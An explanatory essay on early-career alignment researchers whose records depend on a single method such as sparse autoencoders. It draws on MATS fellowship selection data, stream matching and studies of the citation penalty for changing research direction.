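# Early-career alignment researchers whose publication records depend on one method

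## What does it mean for a research record to depend on one method?

A single-method record is a publication record in which all or most papers would lose value if one method proved unhelpful. A method here is a particular research technique, as distinct from the problem it serves. AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and to find out when they do not. Many people enter the field through fellowships, which are programs of a few months under an experienced mentor who usually sets the agenda. A fellow's first paper therefore tends to use the mentor's method. Because methods in this field can gain and lose favor within a few years, a fellow whose later papers use the same method may end up with a record that loses much of its value.

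Ruth is an invented fellow, a composite of common circumstances. She has just finished her fellowship and is applying for her first research job, with a reference from her mentor. Both of her papers are about sparse autoencoders, a technique for interpreting what happens inside language models. One proposes a better way to train them, and the other uses them to detect when a chatbot is flattering its user. Opinion of sparse autoencoders has worsened since she joined the program. How much this hurts her depends on what she gained from the papers and why opinion changed.

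### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Single entries in the list rarely match anything a person could name, because each one takes part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to rewrite the activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Write h for the activations, D for the dictionary and z for the code, which gives the amount of each feature. The aim is h ≈ Dz with nearly every entry of z at zero. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give a standard training objective that amounts to minimising

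$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The squared difference measures how badly the code rebuilds the activations. The penalty adds up the sizes of the entries in z, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts.

In a toy case, the activations are three numbers, h = (3, 4, 2), and the dictionary holds six features. Feature A is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and responds to courtroom language, and feature B is (0, 0, 1) and responds to French. Then 5A + 2B gives exactly h, so the code is (5, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0), with entries that sum to 7. If the dictionary also contains C = (1, 0, 0) and E = (0, 1, 0), then 3C + 4E + 2B rebuilds h just as well, but it needs three features and its entries sum to 9. The penalty is lower for the first code, so training favours it, and a researcher who reads it learns that the text is probably French and about a court case. Real dictionaries are far larger. *Are Sparse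 Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used ones with roughly 16,000 to a million features. The main attraction of an SAE is that researchers don't have to specify which concepts to look for. Barez and colleagues say researchers designed SAEs for open-ended discovery, which means finding out what features a model contains.

A linear probe is a simpler tool, a classifier that researchers train directly on the activations to detect one concept they have chosen. They collect examples with and without the concept and fit one weight per activation. With the toy activations above, a courtroom probe might have weights (0.5, 0.5, −0.2) and an offset of −2, which gives a score of 1.1; a score above zero means "courtroom". Probes take very little extra computation, since the model has computed the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels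 and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the deployment of activation probes, a family that includes the linear probe, to flag misuse of the company's Gemini models. But Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, not whether the model uses it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing deception probes give false alarms on honest answers even in straightforward scenarios.

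When researchers know in advance which concept they want to detect, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and linear probes compete, and the linear probe serves as the baseline, the simpler method against which a new one is compared. Suppose Ruth's SAE detector detects flattery 90 percent of the time. If a linear probe on the same data detects it 70 percent of the time, she has found that her SAE improves on the simpler method, but if the probe reaches 91 percent, she has found only that flattery is easy to detect.

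### What a first paper gives its author

A first paper can give its author knowledge of the method, portable skills (abilities that keep their value after a change of method), a credential, and contacts, including someone who will write a reference. Alumni of MATS, a large AI safety fellowship, name much the same benefits. MATS surveyed them in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 responded. When asked what the program had done for them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The numbers are rough because the respondents were volunteers explaining their own careers, but no benefit was named far more often than the others. An earlier MATS survey, of 72 alumni in 2024, had similar results. In that survey, 49 percent said the program had improved their skills in ways that helped with job applications, 38 percent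 said it had given them credentials employers could understand, and 63 percent had met a research collaborator.

The published results don't distinguish skill with one technique from skill that transfers to others, and that distinction matters a great deal for Ruth.

Her knowledge of the method is the most at risk of losing its value, because nobody will pay her for it if nobody trains SAEs or anything like them. For example, she knows how to spot and restart dead features, which are dictionary entries that almost never activate. Barez and colleagues report that these can make up 10 to 50 percent of the dictionary in a badly tuned SAE. She also knows how to phase in the sparsity penalty early in training so that fewer of them appear.

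Skills that transfer between methods keep their value. One example from the literature on probes is the control task, in which a researcher assigns random labels to the data and trains the same classifier again. The gap between its accuracy on the real and random labels shows how much of the success came from the model's activations and how much from the classifier's capacity to memorise. A researcher who has learned to ask how a tool would score on noise can ask this of any tool. But a stranger who reads the titles of Ruth's papers sees "sparse autoencoder" twice and can't tell that she has this habit.

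Acceptance at a good conference still proves that Ruth can finish a project and get it past reviewers. It once also suggested that she was working on something promising, but that evidence weakens as researchers lose confidence in the method.

Ruth's reference from her mentor may well be the strongest thing she has. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that employers learn more from working with a candidate directly, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. MATS calls this a synthesis of interview impressions, and it has some interest in the finding because it runs a fellowship, but the finding is plausible. A letter about how Ruth thinks, how fast she works and what she does when an experiment breaks should stay useful even if the technique she used falls out of favour.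 It will help her less if everyone who trusts the mentor's judgement also works on SAEs and has stopped hiring for that work.

No published study seems to count how many alignment researchers have single-method records, or to follow them after their method declines. The MATS surveys and interviews covered careers in general, and their published results do not break careers down by method. So the claim that method knowledge fades while portable skills last is an inference from what the techniques involve, and nobody has checked it against what employers do.

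### How a method loses standing

Fewer people may work on a method because it fails to beat a baseline, because a better method replaces it, or because researchers turn to other topics. These causes affect the existing papers on the method quite differently.

Failure against a baseline is the worst of them for an author, because it can make a published claim false. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs as an aid to probing on 113 classification datasets and found no consistent advantage over baselines such as logistic regression on the raw activations. If Ruth's flattery paper compared her detector only with guessing, a reader now has good reason to suspect that a linear probe would have done as well, in which case the paper's main point would no longer hold. This mistake is easy to make, and Kantamneni and colleagues themselves found SAEs promising for spotting spurious correlations and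 poor-quality datasets until simple baselines got similar results. If Ruth's variant paper claimed only that a new training procedure rebuilds activations more accurately, that claim is still true, but readers will care less about it, especially since, as Barez and colleagues note, gains on such measures do not reliably carry over to useful tasks.

If Ruth had run the probe herself and reported that it won, the flattery paper would not be at risk. A record can be entirely about a method without depending on it. The paper by Kantamneni and colleagues is all about SAEs, but it would lose no value if SAEs proved unhelpful. Part of it has also been useful beyond its original question. Kramár and colleagues credit it with introducing the single-head attention probe, a classifier that learns which words in a text deserve the most weight, and they started their own automated search for better designs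 from an attention probe. The two papers share two authors, so this credit is not independent, but Kramár and colleagues also list two other groups that adopted the design.

A research record loses less value when a better method replaces the one it depends on. According to Barez and colleagues, the standard SAE with the penalty shown above now serves mainly as a baseline for newer variants. For the blocks in each layer that transform the activations nonlinearly, they recommend a different tool, the transcoder, which learns how a block's input becomes its output. If Ruth's refinement applies to the old standard SAE, it is obsolete as a tool but has lost much less value as evidence of her skill, since a careful reader can still see whether she controlled her comparisons, reported the runs that went badly and released code that works.

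Even some of her knowledge specific to SAEs would stay useful if transcoders replaced them. Both are trained to minimize a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, so much of what she learned about tuning that penalty should carry over. A team that builds transcoders would have more reason to want her than one that had given up on learned dictionaries after linear probes repeatedly outperformed them.

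A method can also lose researchers' attention without being refuted or replaced. Probing may be an example. Barez and colleagues write that early probing work, which tested whether properties such as syntactic category or sentence length could be read off a layer's activations, flourished between 2016 and 2019. Researchers criticised what others concluded from probes, but the technique still worked, and by 2026 it was informing safeguards in a commercial product. Someone who wrote probing papers in 2018 would have had results that stayed true as interest declined, and might have seen their value rise again years later. A later revival does little for someone who needs a job sooner, so the harm is mostly a matter of timing, and it falls hardest on people with short publication records and short-term funding.

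Real cases mix these causes. A method that is beaten on one task becomes less fashionable for every task, including those where nothing has beaten it. Kantamneni and colleagues said they could not rule out uses for SAEs beyond the ones they tried, and work on SAEs continues. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, describes how to train them. But a recruiter with two hundred applications may remember only that SAEs have gone out of fashion, and mark down Ruth's sound variant paper along with her shaky flattery paper.

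### Method, problem and mentor

Platt (1964) complained in *Strong Inference* that scientists had become "method-oriented" when they should have been "problem-oriented". He worried that routine work was crowding out decisive experiments. He was not writing about careers, but the distinction is useful there too.

A researcher who studies only deception by language models, using whatever tools are available, has a record that depends on a problem. If one tool works poorly, she can switch to another and keep everything she has learned about deception. Natarajan and colleagues, for instance, found that a single general-purpose probe improved detection by just 0.032 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, improved it by 0.108. Someone committed to the problem could follow up on that difference. The risk to her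 is that other people may solve the problem, decide that it was badly posed, or stop funding it. She would then need to apply her techniques to a new question. Ruth instead needs a second technique, which she could probably learn most easily on a problem she already knows. She could start by redoing the flattery study with a linear probe.

A record can also depend on a mentor. If Ruth's mentor chose the question, suggested the experiments and introduced her to everyone she knows in the field, she could change both method and problem and still leave an employer unsure what she can do alone. Some of the organisations that MATS interviewed raised this worry, saying that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision. A project of her own choosing would help, as would a second referee who has seen her work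 without her mentor, but learning to train probes would not. A fellow straight out of a program often depends on one mentor, one problem and one method, because she took on the problem and the method when she chose the mentor.

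## How do fellowship streams tie a fellow to a mentor's method?

At MATS, much of the tie to a mentor's method forms before a fellow runs any experiments. MATS divides its fellows into streams, groups that work under one or more mentors on a shared research agenda, and applicants choose among the streams before they have worked with any of the mentors. If a mentor supervises only work on SAEs, a fellow settles on that method by accepting the place. In some other streams, fellows can leave the choice open for weeks.

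MATS's choice of mentors limits a fellow's options before she applies. MATS describes a "chain of trust" in which it picks advisors, the advisors help pick mentors, the mentors pick fellows, and the fellows often pick their projects. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for a total of about 223 fellows, when MATS expected to take 80. Twelve advisors rated the mentor applications. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of 7 out of 10 or higher, and took some with averages between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research. Even a strong applicant will struggle to find a place if none of the accepted mentors cares about the method she wants to use.

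### From application to match

In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year, and selection differs slightly between them. In the newest version, used for the cohort that starts in January 2027, applicants first choose one or more of seven tracks, which are broad areas such as theory, biosecurity or empirical research. The choice of track hardly restricts their method, since SAEs, linear probes and behavioural tests of chatbots would all fit in the empirical track. Empirical applicants then take one or two standardised tests of research taste and technical skill, and those who pass apply to particular streams and rank them.

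Ruth narrows her methods when she picks streams, and she has little to go on except the mentors' own descriptions. MATS lets her apply to any number of streams within the tracks where she has advanced. The mentors read the applications, often hold interviews or set work tests, and rank the people they want. MATS combines their rankings with the applicants' rankings to decide the offers, so the mentors have a large say in which of her chosen methods Ruth gets.

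A fellow may not get the stream she wanted most. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* covers the 108 people who accepted offers for summer 2026. Forty of them (37 percent) joined the stream they had ranked first, and 66 (61 percent) joined one of their top three. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and 18 had no ranking on file. A lower choice may still use the same method as a higher one, so these numbers don't show how many fellows got a method they hadn't wanted. But they are a reason not to assume that a fellow's first paper reflects her own view of which method is most promising.

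### How the summer 2026 formula weighed earlier experience

Applicants to the empirical track in summer 2026 had to pass another filter before mentors reviewed them, and it favoured people who already worked in the stream's area. The details come from MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, an unsigned working analysis from a larger May 2026 set. MATS's public advice to applicants confirms that relevance counts, saying that the strongest candidates have "a track record of research or competency relevant to their chosen stream", but it does not give the filter's formula.

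According to the analysis, MATS had language models grade each applicant's materials against rubrics and combined the grades as

$$\text{score} = 0.50\,mR + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S$$

Here R stands for research skills, T for technical execution and S for soft skills. Technical execution is a weighted average of machine learning engineering (50 percent), software engineering (30 percent) and mathematics (20 percent). The multiplier m is 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams she is applying to, 0.85 if adjacent and 0.60 if distant. Applicants formally chose their streams only after this stage, so the graders presumably relied on interests that applicants had listed earlier. Roughly the top 600 applicants went on to mentor review, although other parts of the analysis give higher counts.

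If three applicants each score 80 out of 100 for research skills and 70 for both technical execution and soft skills, the one with direct experience gets a total of 40 + 24.5 + 10.5 = 75. For the applicant with adjacent experience, the research term falls from 40 to 34 and the total to 69. For the one with distant experience, the research term falls to 24 and the total to 59. Even with perfect marks for technical execution and soft skills, the third applicant would reach only 74, one point below the first.

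If Ruth applied for a second fellowship with two SAE papers, she would therefore score best in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, and could lose 16 points by applying to a stream in another area, such as cybersecurity. She would probably lose far fewer points, or none, by moving from SAEs to linear probes, because the multiplier depends on how well her experience fits the stream, and experience with either technique would suit many interpretability streams. The formula ties people to a research area more than to a technique. It is also defensible, because a fellow who spends the first month of a three-month program learning the basics will get less done.

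MATS tested the multipliers on 480 applicants who had reached mentor review and had complete scores, 65 of whom had been ranked by at least one stream. Under the existing formula, the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one was 0.674, compared with 0.5 if the scores were useless. MATS then tried adjacent multipliers from 0.7 to 1.0 and distant multipliers from 0.4 to 0.7. The best combination's result was within 0.01 of the existing one's, and MATS concluded that it had no reason to change the multipliers.

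This is weak support for the discount, because the test measures how well the multipliers predict mentors' rankings, not the quality of anyone's later research. If mentors prefer people who already know their methods, a formula that favours those people will predict the rankings well even if outsiders would have done better work. The test also leaves out the people whom the discount hurt most, because all 480 applicants had already passed the filter. And since MATS never tried a distant multiplier above 0.7, it can't tell whether removing the discount would have worked just as well.

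Scores on a general programming test predicted who got into MATS, but MATS (2026), an overview of the same set of analyses, reports that across three cohorts they had almost no correlation with mentors' later evaluations. The weak correlation is probably partly an artefact, because mentors evaluate only the people they admit, most of whom scored well. Still, relevant experience could also predict admission without predicting performance. MATS had no mentor evaluations for the summer 2026 cohort when it made the analysis. For three earlier cohorts, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that all the available application data explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' evaluations, in samples of 55 to 67 fellows.

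Relevant experience seems to have mattered most in interpretability, Ruth's area. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how strongly each part of an applicant's score predicted being ranked in each family of streams. In interpretability streams, applicants who scored one standard deviation higher on research skills, after the relevance multiplier, had about 2.2 times the odds of being ranked. The figure was about 1.3 for control, which tries to keep AI systems safe even if they misbehave on purpose, and 1.1 for tests of dangerous capabilities. These estimates rest on a few dozen ranked applicants in each family, and the measure mixes skill with relevance, so interpretability mentors may have cared mainly about skill. The estimates also exclude the stream run by Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, because he runs his own selection process.

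### Who chooses the project

Once fellows arrive, how much freedom they have depends heavily on their mentor. The streams below are from the autumn 2026 cohort, as MATS described them to applicants.

| Stream | Who proposes the project | What the fellow can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive cybersecurity benchmarks | The mentors assign the direction | How to carry it out |
| Scheming, meaning covert misbehaviour by AI systems | The mentors set the broad direction | Details, in discussion with the mentors |
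| Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks | Mentor and fellow discuss options | Her preferences count alongside the center's goals |
| Anthropic Stream | Researchers pitch projects, and fellows may pitch too | Which projects to try and how to rank them |
| AI for biosecurity | The fellow, within or near the mentor's themes | The project itself, if the mentor agrees |

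In the Anthropic Stream, which the AI company Anthropic runs, fellows have about a week to try out projects before they submit their preferences. From the second week they work on an assigned project, and whoever pitched it becomes their main mentor and makes the decisions at important milestones. Someone in Ruth's position would get to compare many methods before committing to one, which most newcomers never get to do. But the assigned project would still determine her mentor, her problem and probably her method.

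If a stream is about a problem, a fellow can have little say over her project and still leave with a varied record. Megan Kinniment, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lets fellows pick from a list of projects or suggest others. The examples in MATS's *Megan Kinniment* include training agents with reinforcement learning, modelling how agents perform on multi-step tasks, and building tests in which a model has the chance to sabotage a product. A fellow who did two of these would have used quite different methods. At the Alignment Research Center, by contrast, most fellows work on several projects and some have several mentors, but all of the work contributes to one theoretical approach.

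Even interpretability streams differ in how closely they tie a fellow to one method. For summer 2026, Nanda told applicants that a project could involve studying a model's internals or just reading and editing its written reasoning, whichever suited the problem. Arthur Conmy's stream evaluated interpretability techniques on safety problems, and MATS lists comparison with baselines as part of that work. A fellow in his stream could write only about SAEs and still build a record like that of Kantamneni and colleagues, which keeps its value if SAEs turn out to be useless.

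In the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, mentors most commonly "shaped" fellows' research, although MATS found that some assigned topics or presented a list. An employer who sees "MATS" on a résumé therefore can't tell how much choice the fellow had. The stream also influences whom a fellow gets to know. In winter 2024–25, the median fellow shared a mentor with two others, so the colleagues she saw most were probably learning from the same person.

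### The main phase and the extension

The main phase of MATS lasted 12 weeks in summer 2026 and lasts 10 in the autumn. Most fellows settle the scope of their project with their mentor in the early weeks, when MATS (2026) expects them to refine or rethink their first idea. Traditionally they hand in a research plan about halfway through and present their results at the end. If a fellow in the ten-week program finds at the halfway point that her method doesn't work, she has about five weeks to learn another and produce something to present. She might manage this by training linear probes on activations she had already collected. She would be much less likely to succeed if the new method needed different data or a different kind of mathematics.

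Fellows may publish less when they change course, judging by two older MATS cohorts. In the summer 2023 program, more fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field at the end than at the start. In winter 2023–24 the number fell, though over 60 percent still named it at the end. MATS suggested that the winter fellows had concentrated on a publishable project "instead of pivoting repeatedly or working on unpublishable work". This was a guess based on two small cohorts, and MATS didn't separate changes of method from changes of topic. But if program staff believe it, they have a reason to encourage fellows to stick with what they started.

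After the main phase, fellows can apply for an extension of six to twelve months of funded research. About three quarters of them continue. The decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work from the main phase, so the mentor who supplied the method also influences whether the fellow gets the extension. A fellow who has shown that the method fails can't be sure in advance that her mentor will endorse her, though a fair-minded mentor will. She also needs the endorsement when a project that visibly continues the mentor's agenda is easiest to support.

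Yet the extension is also Ruth's best chance to change methods. MATS expects extension fellows to work with a high degree of autonomy, and estimates that the extension makes up about 60 percent of all the time fellows spend in the program. In six months, Ruth could have learned linear probing and written a paper with it, or she could have finished her paper on training SAEs and followed it with the one on flattery. The second plan is less risky in the short run, because she already has the code and a mentor who knows the literature, but it leaves her with a single-method record. There seem to be no published figures on how many fellows change methods during the extension.

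### What employers reward

The tie grows stronger after the program ends because employers give weight to a trusted colleague's endorsement. MATS concluded from its hiring interviews in late 2025 that they do so mainly because there are too few senior researchers to supervise new staff. An organisation that can train only one or two juniors wants to be sure about them, and a mentor whose judgement it already trusts can offer more assurance than a paper. For most new fellows, the obvious person to ask for an endorsement is the mentor whose method they used.

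Those employers also wanted people who would carry on existing work. MATS reports a strong preference for "Iterators", researchers who can quickly run experiments on an established agenda. This helps Ruth as long as someone is hiring for an agenda that uses SAEs, since she can start without much training. It also gave her a sensible career reason to go deeper into one method during her fellowship. If she made a mistake, it was assuming that the agenda would stay established.

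Most of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who create new research paradigms, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. If they are right, two competent papers on a mentor's method will impress employers less, even when the method is thriving. These forecasts are drawn from one interviewer's impressions, and MATS told a reader that it had not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report had held up.

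The 2025 alumni survey only partly fits this picture. In its written summary, MATS concludes that alumni named connections and credentials more often than skills, but in its own table research or technical skill ranks first, just ahead of a stronger résumé and well ahead of a mentor's reference. The survey therefore doesn't show that fellowships work mainly by vouching for people, but it does suggest why a reference matters so much early on. Only about 12 of the 33 respondents from the two most recent cohorts reported any publication since the program, and the true share may be lower because respondents chose to take part and were probably doing better than average. An employer considering someone with one paper or none has to rely on what the mentor says.

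References may also help fellows get into their next program. In the summer 2026 data, 19.6 percent of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation received a ranking from at least one stream, compared with 7.2 percent of the rest, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Much of that difference must arise because people with such referees also tend to have more relevant experience. Among empirical applicants who had reached mentor review, having such a referee predicted a ranking only slightly better than chance. Still, if Ruth applied again, her best reference and her relevance multiplier would both favour the area she was already in.

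### Does the mentor pool shape fellows' interests?

People who follow MATS disagree about how much of this the program causes. The argument began over the winter 2023–24 cohort, in which 52 percent of the final presentations featured interpretability. A critic who worked in AI policy argued publicly that MATS has a lot of influence over fellows' interests because it chooses both the mentors and the fellows. He thought the program had too many interpretability mentors and too few governance mentors. To show that a program could choose differently, he cited ERA, another fellowship, which planned to have two thirds of its fellows work on governance, including technical governance.

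MATS staff replied that they could only offer the mentors they could find. They had approached 25 governance researchers for the next two cohorts, and seven had expressed interest. The staff also thought many fellows wanted jobs at large AI companies because those companies had leading teams in the fellows' existing research areas. A mentor added that fellows often want to stay in the field they worked on at MATS.

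Fellows may stay in interpretability because the program trained them in it, or because they were already keen on it when they applied and chose their streams accordingly. The staff member noted that fellows had been strongly selected to work on those particular agendas. If selection explains most of the pattern, Ruth would probably have ended up with SAE papers whatever MATS did.

In a later discussion, one commenter argued that mentors should decide whom they take, and that MATS influences the result mainly through its choice of mentors. The commenter thereby conceded much of the critic's point, because the critic had objected to that choice. Another commenter replied with a worry similar to the critic's, recalling that between a third and a half of the projects in that winter cohort had been on mechanistic interpretability. This commenter argued that the field would be worse off if MATS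 had kept sending strong engineers into mechanistic interpretability who lacked the skills to judge how useful the work was and deferred to a particular set of senior researchers.

In its account of the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS compared its roughly 60 fellows with a field of about 500 technical researchers and warned that too many mentors with one style of research might "unintentionally steer" the field. It planned to reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability, and in winter 2024–25 it accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor. The mentor pool therefore depends on more than who wants to mentor, and the critic is right that MATS decides what is on offer.

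It is harder to tell whether fellows' interests follow the streams on offer. MATS also reported strong interest in mechanistic interpretability among applicants, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of what applicants wanted before and after the mentor pool changed. The matching records could help. If fellows who ranked their stream fourth or lower still use its methods three years later about as often as fellows who ranked it first, the placement probably shaped them. If most of the fellows who ranked it low have returned to what they originally wanted to study, their interests probably predate MATS's choice of mentors.

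## What does changing method cost an early-career researcher?

Changing method takes time and makes some of a researcher's skills, credentials and contacts less useful. How much she loses depends heavily on how far she moves. If Ruth went from SAEs to linear probes, she could keep her flattery dataset and her code for collecting activations, and could probably fit a first probe within a day. A publishable paper would take longer, because she would have to learn which comparisons reviewers of probing papers expect. If she took up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, she would need new code and probably months of practice. In both cases, her SAE papers and her mentor's reference would be weaker evidence of her fitness for the new work.

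These are guesses based on what the techniques involve. Nobody seems to have measured what alignment researchers lose by changing method, or published how often fellows change method or research area after a program. The best evidence comes from studies of scientists in general, and most of it is about changes of topic rather than method.

### The pivot penalty

The largest of these studies is by Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*. They measured how far each paper departs from its author's recent work, then checked how often other researchers went on to cite it. The measure relies on reference lists. For each author, they count how often she cited each journal in her papers of the previous three years, and they do the same for the new paper. Write x for the list of earlier counts and y for the list of new ones. The size of the pivot is one minus the cosine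 of the angle between the two lists:

$$\text{pivot} = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum, over all journals, of the product of each journal's two counts. The denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Pivot ranges from 0, for an author who cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, to 1, for an author who cites none of the journals she cited before.

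Suppose a biologist's recent papers contain 30 citations to journal A, 40 to journal B and none to journal C, so x = (30, 40, 0). Her new paper cites B six times and C eight times, so y = (0, 6, 8). The dot product of x and y is 240 and their lengths are 50 and 10, so the cosine is 240/500 = 0.48. Her pivot is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. For a paper with several authors, Hill and colleagues average the authors' pivots.

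Three researchers who published on COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the scale. One had previously studied a coronavirus in camels and other kinds of virus from bats, and had a pivot of 0.18. Another had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines and moved to a vaccine for the new virus, a pivot of 0.51. The third had modelled crime data and moved to forecasting the spread of the disease, a pivot of 0.95.

Hill and colleagues call a paper a hit if it is among the 5 percent most cited in its field and year. Across 25.8 million papers, 7.4 percent of those with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest. Papers with the smallest pivots averaged about 30 percent more citations than the mean for their field and year, and those with the largest averaged about 55 percent fewer. The relationship between pivot size and citation impact was negative in 93.5 percent of the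 153 fields with enough papers to test, and in most fields it has grown steeper over time.

For someone with two papers, the chance of publishing a third may matter more than the chance of a hit. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018 (papers posted online before or instead of formal publication). Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots appeared in a journal or other formal venue within five years, compared with only about two thirds of those with the largest. If this held for research in general, counting the papers that weren't formally published would lower the hit rate for the largest pivots from 2.2 percent to about 1.5 percent.

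Some of the gap exists because researchers who make large pivots differ from those who make small ones. Hill and colleagues therefore compared each author's papers only with her other papers. In a sample from 2005 to 2010, the estimated difference in hit rate between a pivot of 0 and a pivot of 1 was 7.5 percentage points across all authors, 4.1 points within authors, and 3.1 points among papers by the same author in the same journal. Papers in the same journal reach much the same readers, so an unfamiliar audience might account for about a quarter of the within-author penalty. Knowing less about the new area could explain the rest. But an author may also pivot when her old line of work has stopped producing good ideas, and comparing her papers with each other doesn't correct for that.

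Being new to research doesn't seem to protect anyone from the penalty for changing method. Across all authors, the penalty for a full pivot started at 6.4 points and grew by about 0.1 points with each year of a career. The within-author estimates were instead larger for newer researchers, at 5.0 points for authors in their first three years, 3.7 in years four to nine and 3.1 after that, but the difference between the youngest and oldest groups could be due to chance. The young authors in that comparison were also unusual, because Hill and colleagues restricted it to people with five papers in the previous three years. They excluded anyone with fewer than five works from the whole study, so Ruth would not be in it.

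### When the work underneath fails

Researchers usually choose when to pivot, which makes it hard to know whether the pivot caused the weaker paper. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for people whom an outside event had pushed to pivot. Starting from 13,455 retracted papers, they found 164,988 researchers who had cited one of them before its retraction but had not co-written it. The retractions cast doubt on some of the work these researchers had built on, through no fault of their own.

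As controls, the team used 162,793 researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year as a retracted one, matched on how much they had published beforehand. The team then compared how each group's work changed after the retraction date, which cancels out fixed differences between people and trends that affect everyone.

After a paper was retracted, researchers who had cited it made larger pivots than the controls did, by 0.025 on the scale from 0 to 1, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among the 18,505 who had cited the paper at least twice, and so had presumably relied on it more, pivots grew by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 points. That is a substantial loss, since only 5 percent of papers are hits.

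Hill and colleagues found something similar in a much smaller case from psychology. In 2015 a large project reported that it had repeated 100 psychology studies published in 2008 and that 64 had failed to replicate. Afterwards, the 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the failed studies, again excluding the original authors, pivoted slightly more than matched controls, by 0.014, and their hit rate fell by 1.5 points. Ruth's case is closer to this than to a retraction, because nobody withdrew the papers she had built on, but other researchers' test results made her line of work look less promising.

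Pivoting probably didn't cause the whole decline in either case, though. Hill and colleagues estimated how large the penalty for a full pivot would have to be if it had. For the retractions, it would be 16 percentage points, or 19 among the repeat citers, compared with 7.5 in the ordinary comparison across authors. For psychology it would be 112 points, which is impossible, since a probability can't fall by more than 100. These estimates extrapolate from very small moves to a complete change of direction, and the psychology figure is extremely imprecise, so they are too rough to take literally. But the retractions and failed replications probably also hurt people in ways unrelated to pivoting. A researcher might have had to abandon half-finished projects, for example, or found that fewer people cared about the area she stayed in.

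That matters for Ruth because she is choosing between moving and staying with a declining method, and the study doesn't compare people who moved after a retraction with people who stayed. If interest in SAE papers keeps falling, her third one will also face a penalty. She might lose a few points by switching and still do better than if she had stayed.

She might also lose less by moving to a topic that many people want to read about. Hill and colleagues studied COVID-19 research as a case where a new problem drew scientists in. They judged each paper by its journal's past hit rate, because the papers were too recent to have gathered many citations. Among COVID-19 papers, larger pivots went with worse outcomes in 59.5 percent of the 111 fields they could test, compared with 89.5 percent of fields for other research from the same year. Some of that difference is probably noise, since many fields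 had few COVID-19 papers, and larger pivots still went with worse outcomes when they pooled all the fields.

Working with collaborators didn't remove the penalty either. COVID papers had on average 1.5 more coauthors than other papers in their fields, and an unusual number of those coauthors had never worked together before. Larger teams and teams with new coauthors tended to have more impact, but within each kind of team, bigger pivots still went with worse results. If Ruth joined a group that already trained probes, she would probably write a better paper than she would alone, but probably not as good as one by the group's existing members.

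### Does a change of method count as a pivot?

The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, commissioned an evaluation of an earlier version of the study. According to Kao and Reinstein's *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2025), the evaluator praised the study's data and breadth but thought it had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The evaluator also suggested other explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences, and questioned measuring pivots by journal when fields were available.

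The published version answers some of this well. Hill and colleagues found similar penalties when they counted citations over two, five and ten years, whereas the penalty should shrink over time if work in a new area simply took longer to win recognition. The penalty also persisted when they used 154 fields instead of journals. Their answer on benefits is less complete. They found that papers with large pivots more often combined sources that are rarely cited together, which suggests that pivoting brings something new into science. But they measured the success of the new paper, and a researcher who changes method may hope for most of the benefit from later papers.

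Measuring a pivot by the journals cited causes a more basic problem for Ruth. SAE researchers and probe researchers publish in the same few places, so she could change method completely while citing almost the same venues. Suppose her SAE papers cited 20 preprints from one server and 10 papers each from the 2023 and 2024 editions of a machine learning conference. Her new paper on probes cites 20 preprints from the same server and 10 papers each from the 2024 and 2025 editions. If the measure treated the conference as one venue, her pivot would be 0.

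The database that Hill and colleagues used lists each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal. If it counts the preprint server as one venue, Ruth's earlier citations by venue are x = (20, 10, 10, 0) and her new ones are y = (20, 0, 10, 10). Their dot product is 500 and each list has a length of √600, so her pivot is 1 − 500/600, or about 0.17. She would have got the same 0.17 if she had written a third SAE paper and cited more recent work, so the whole pivot comes from the years of the proceedings she cites, not from her change of method.

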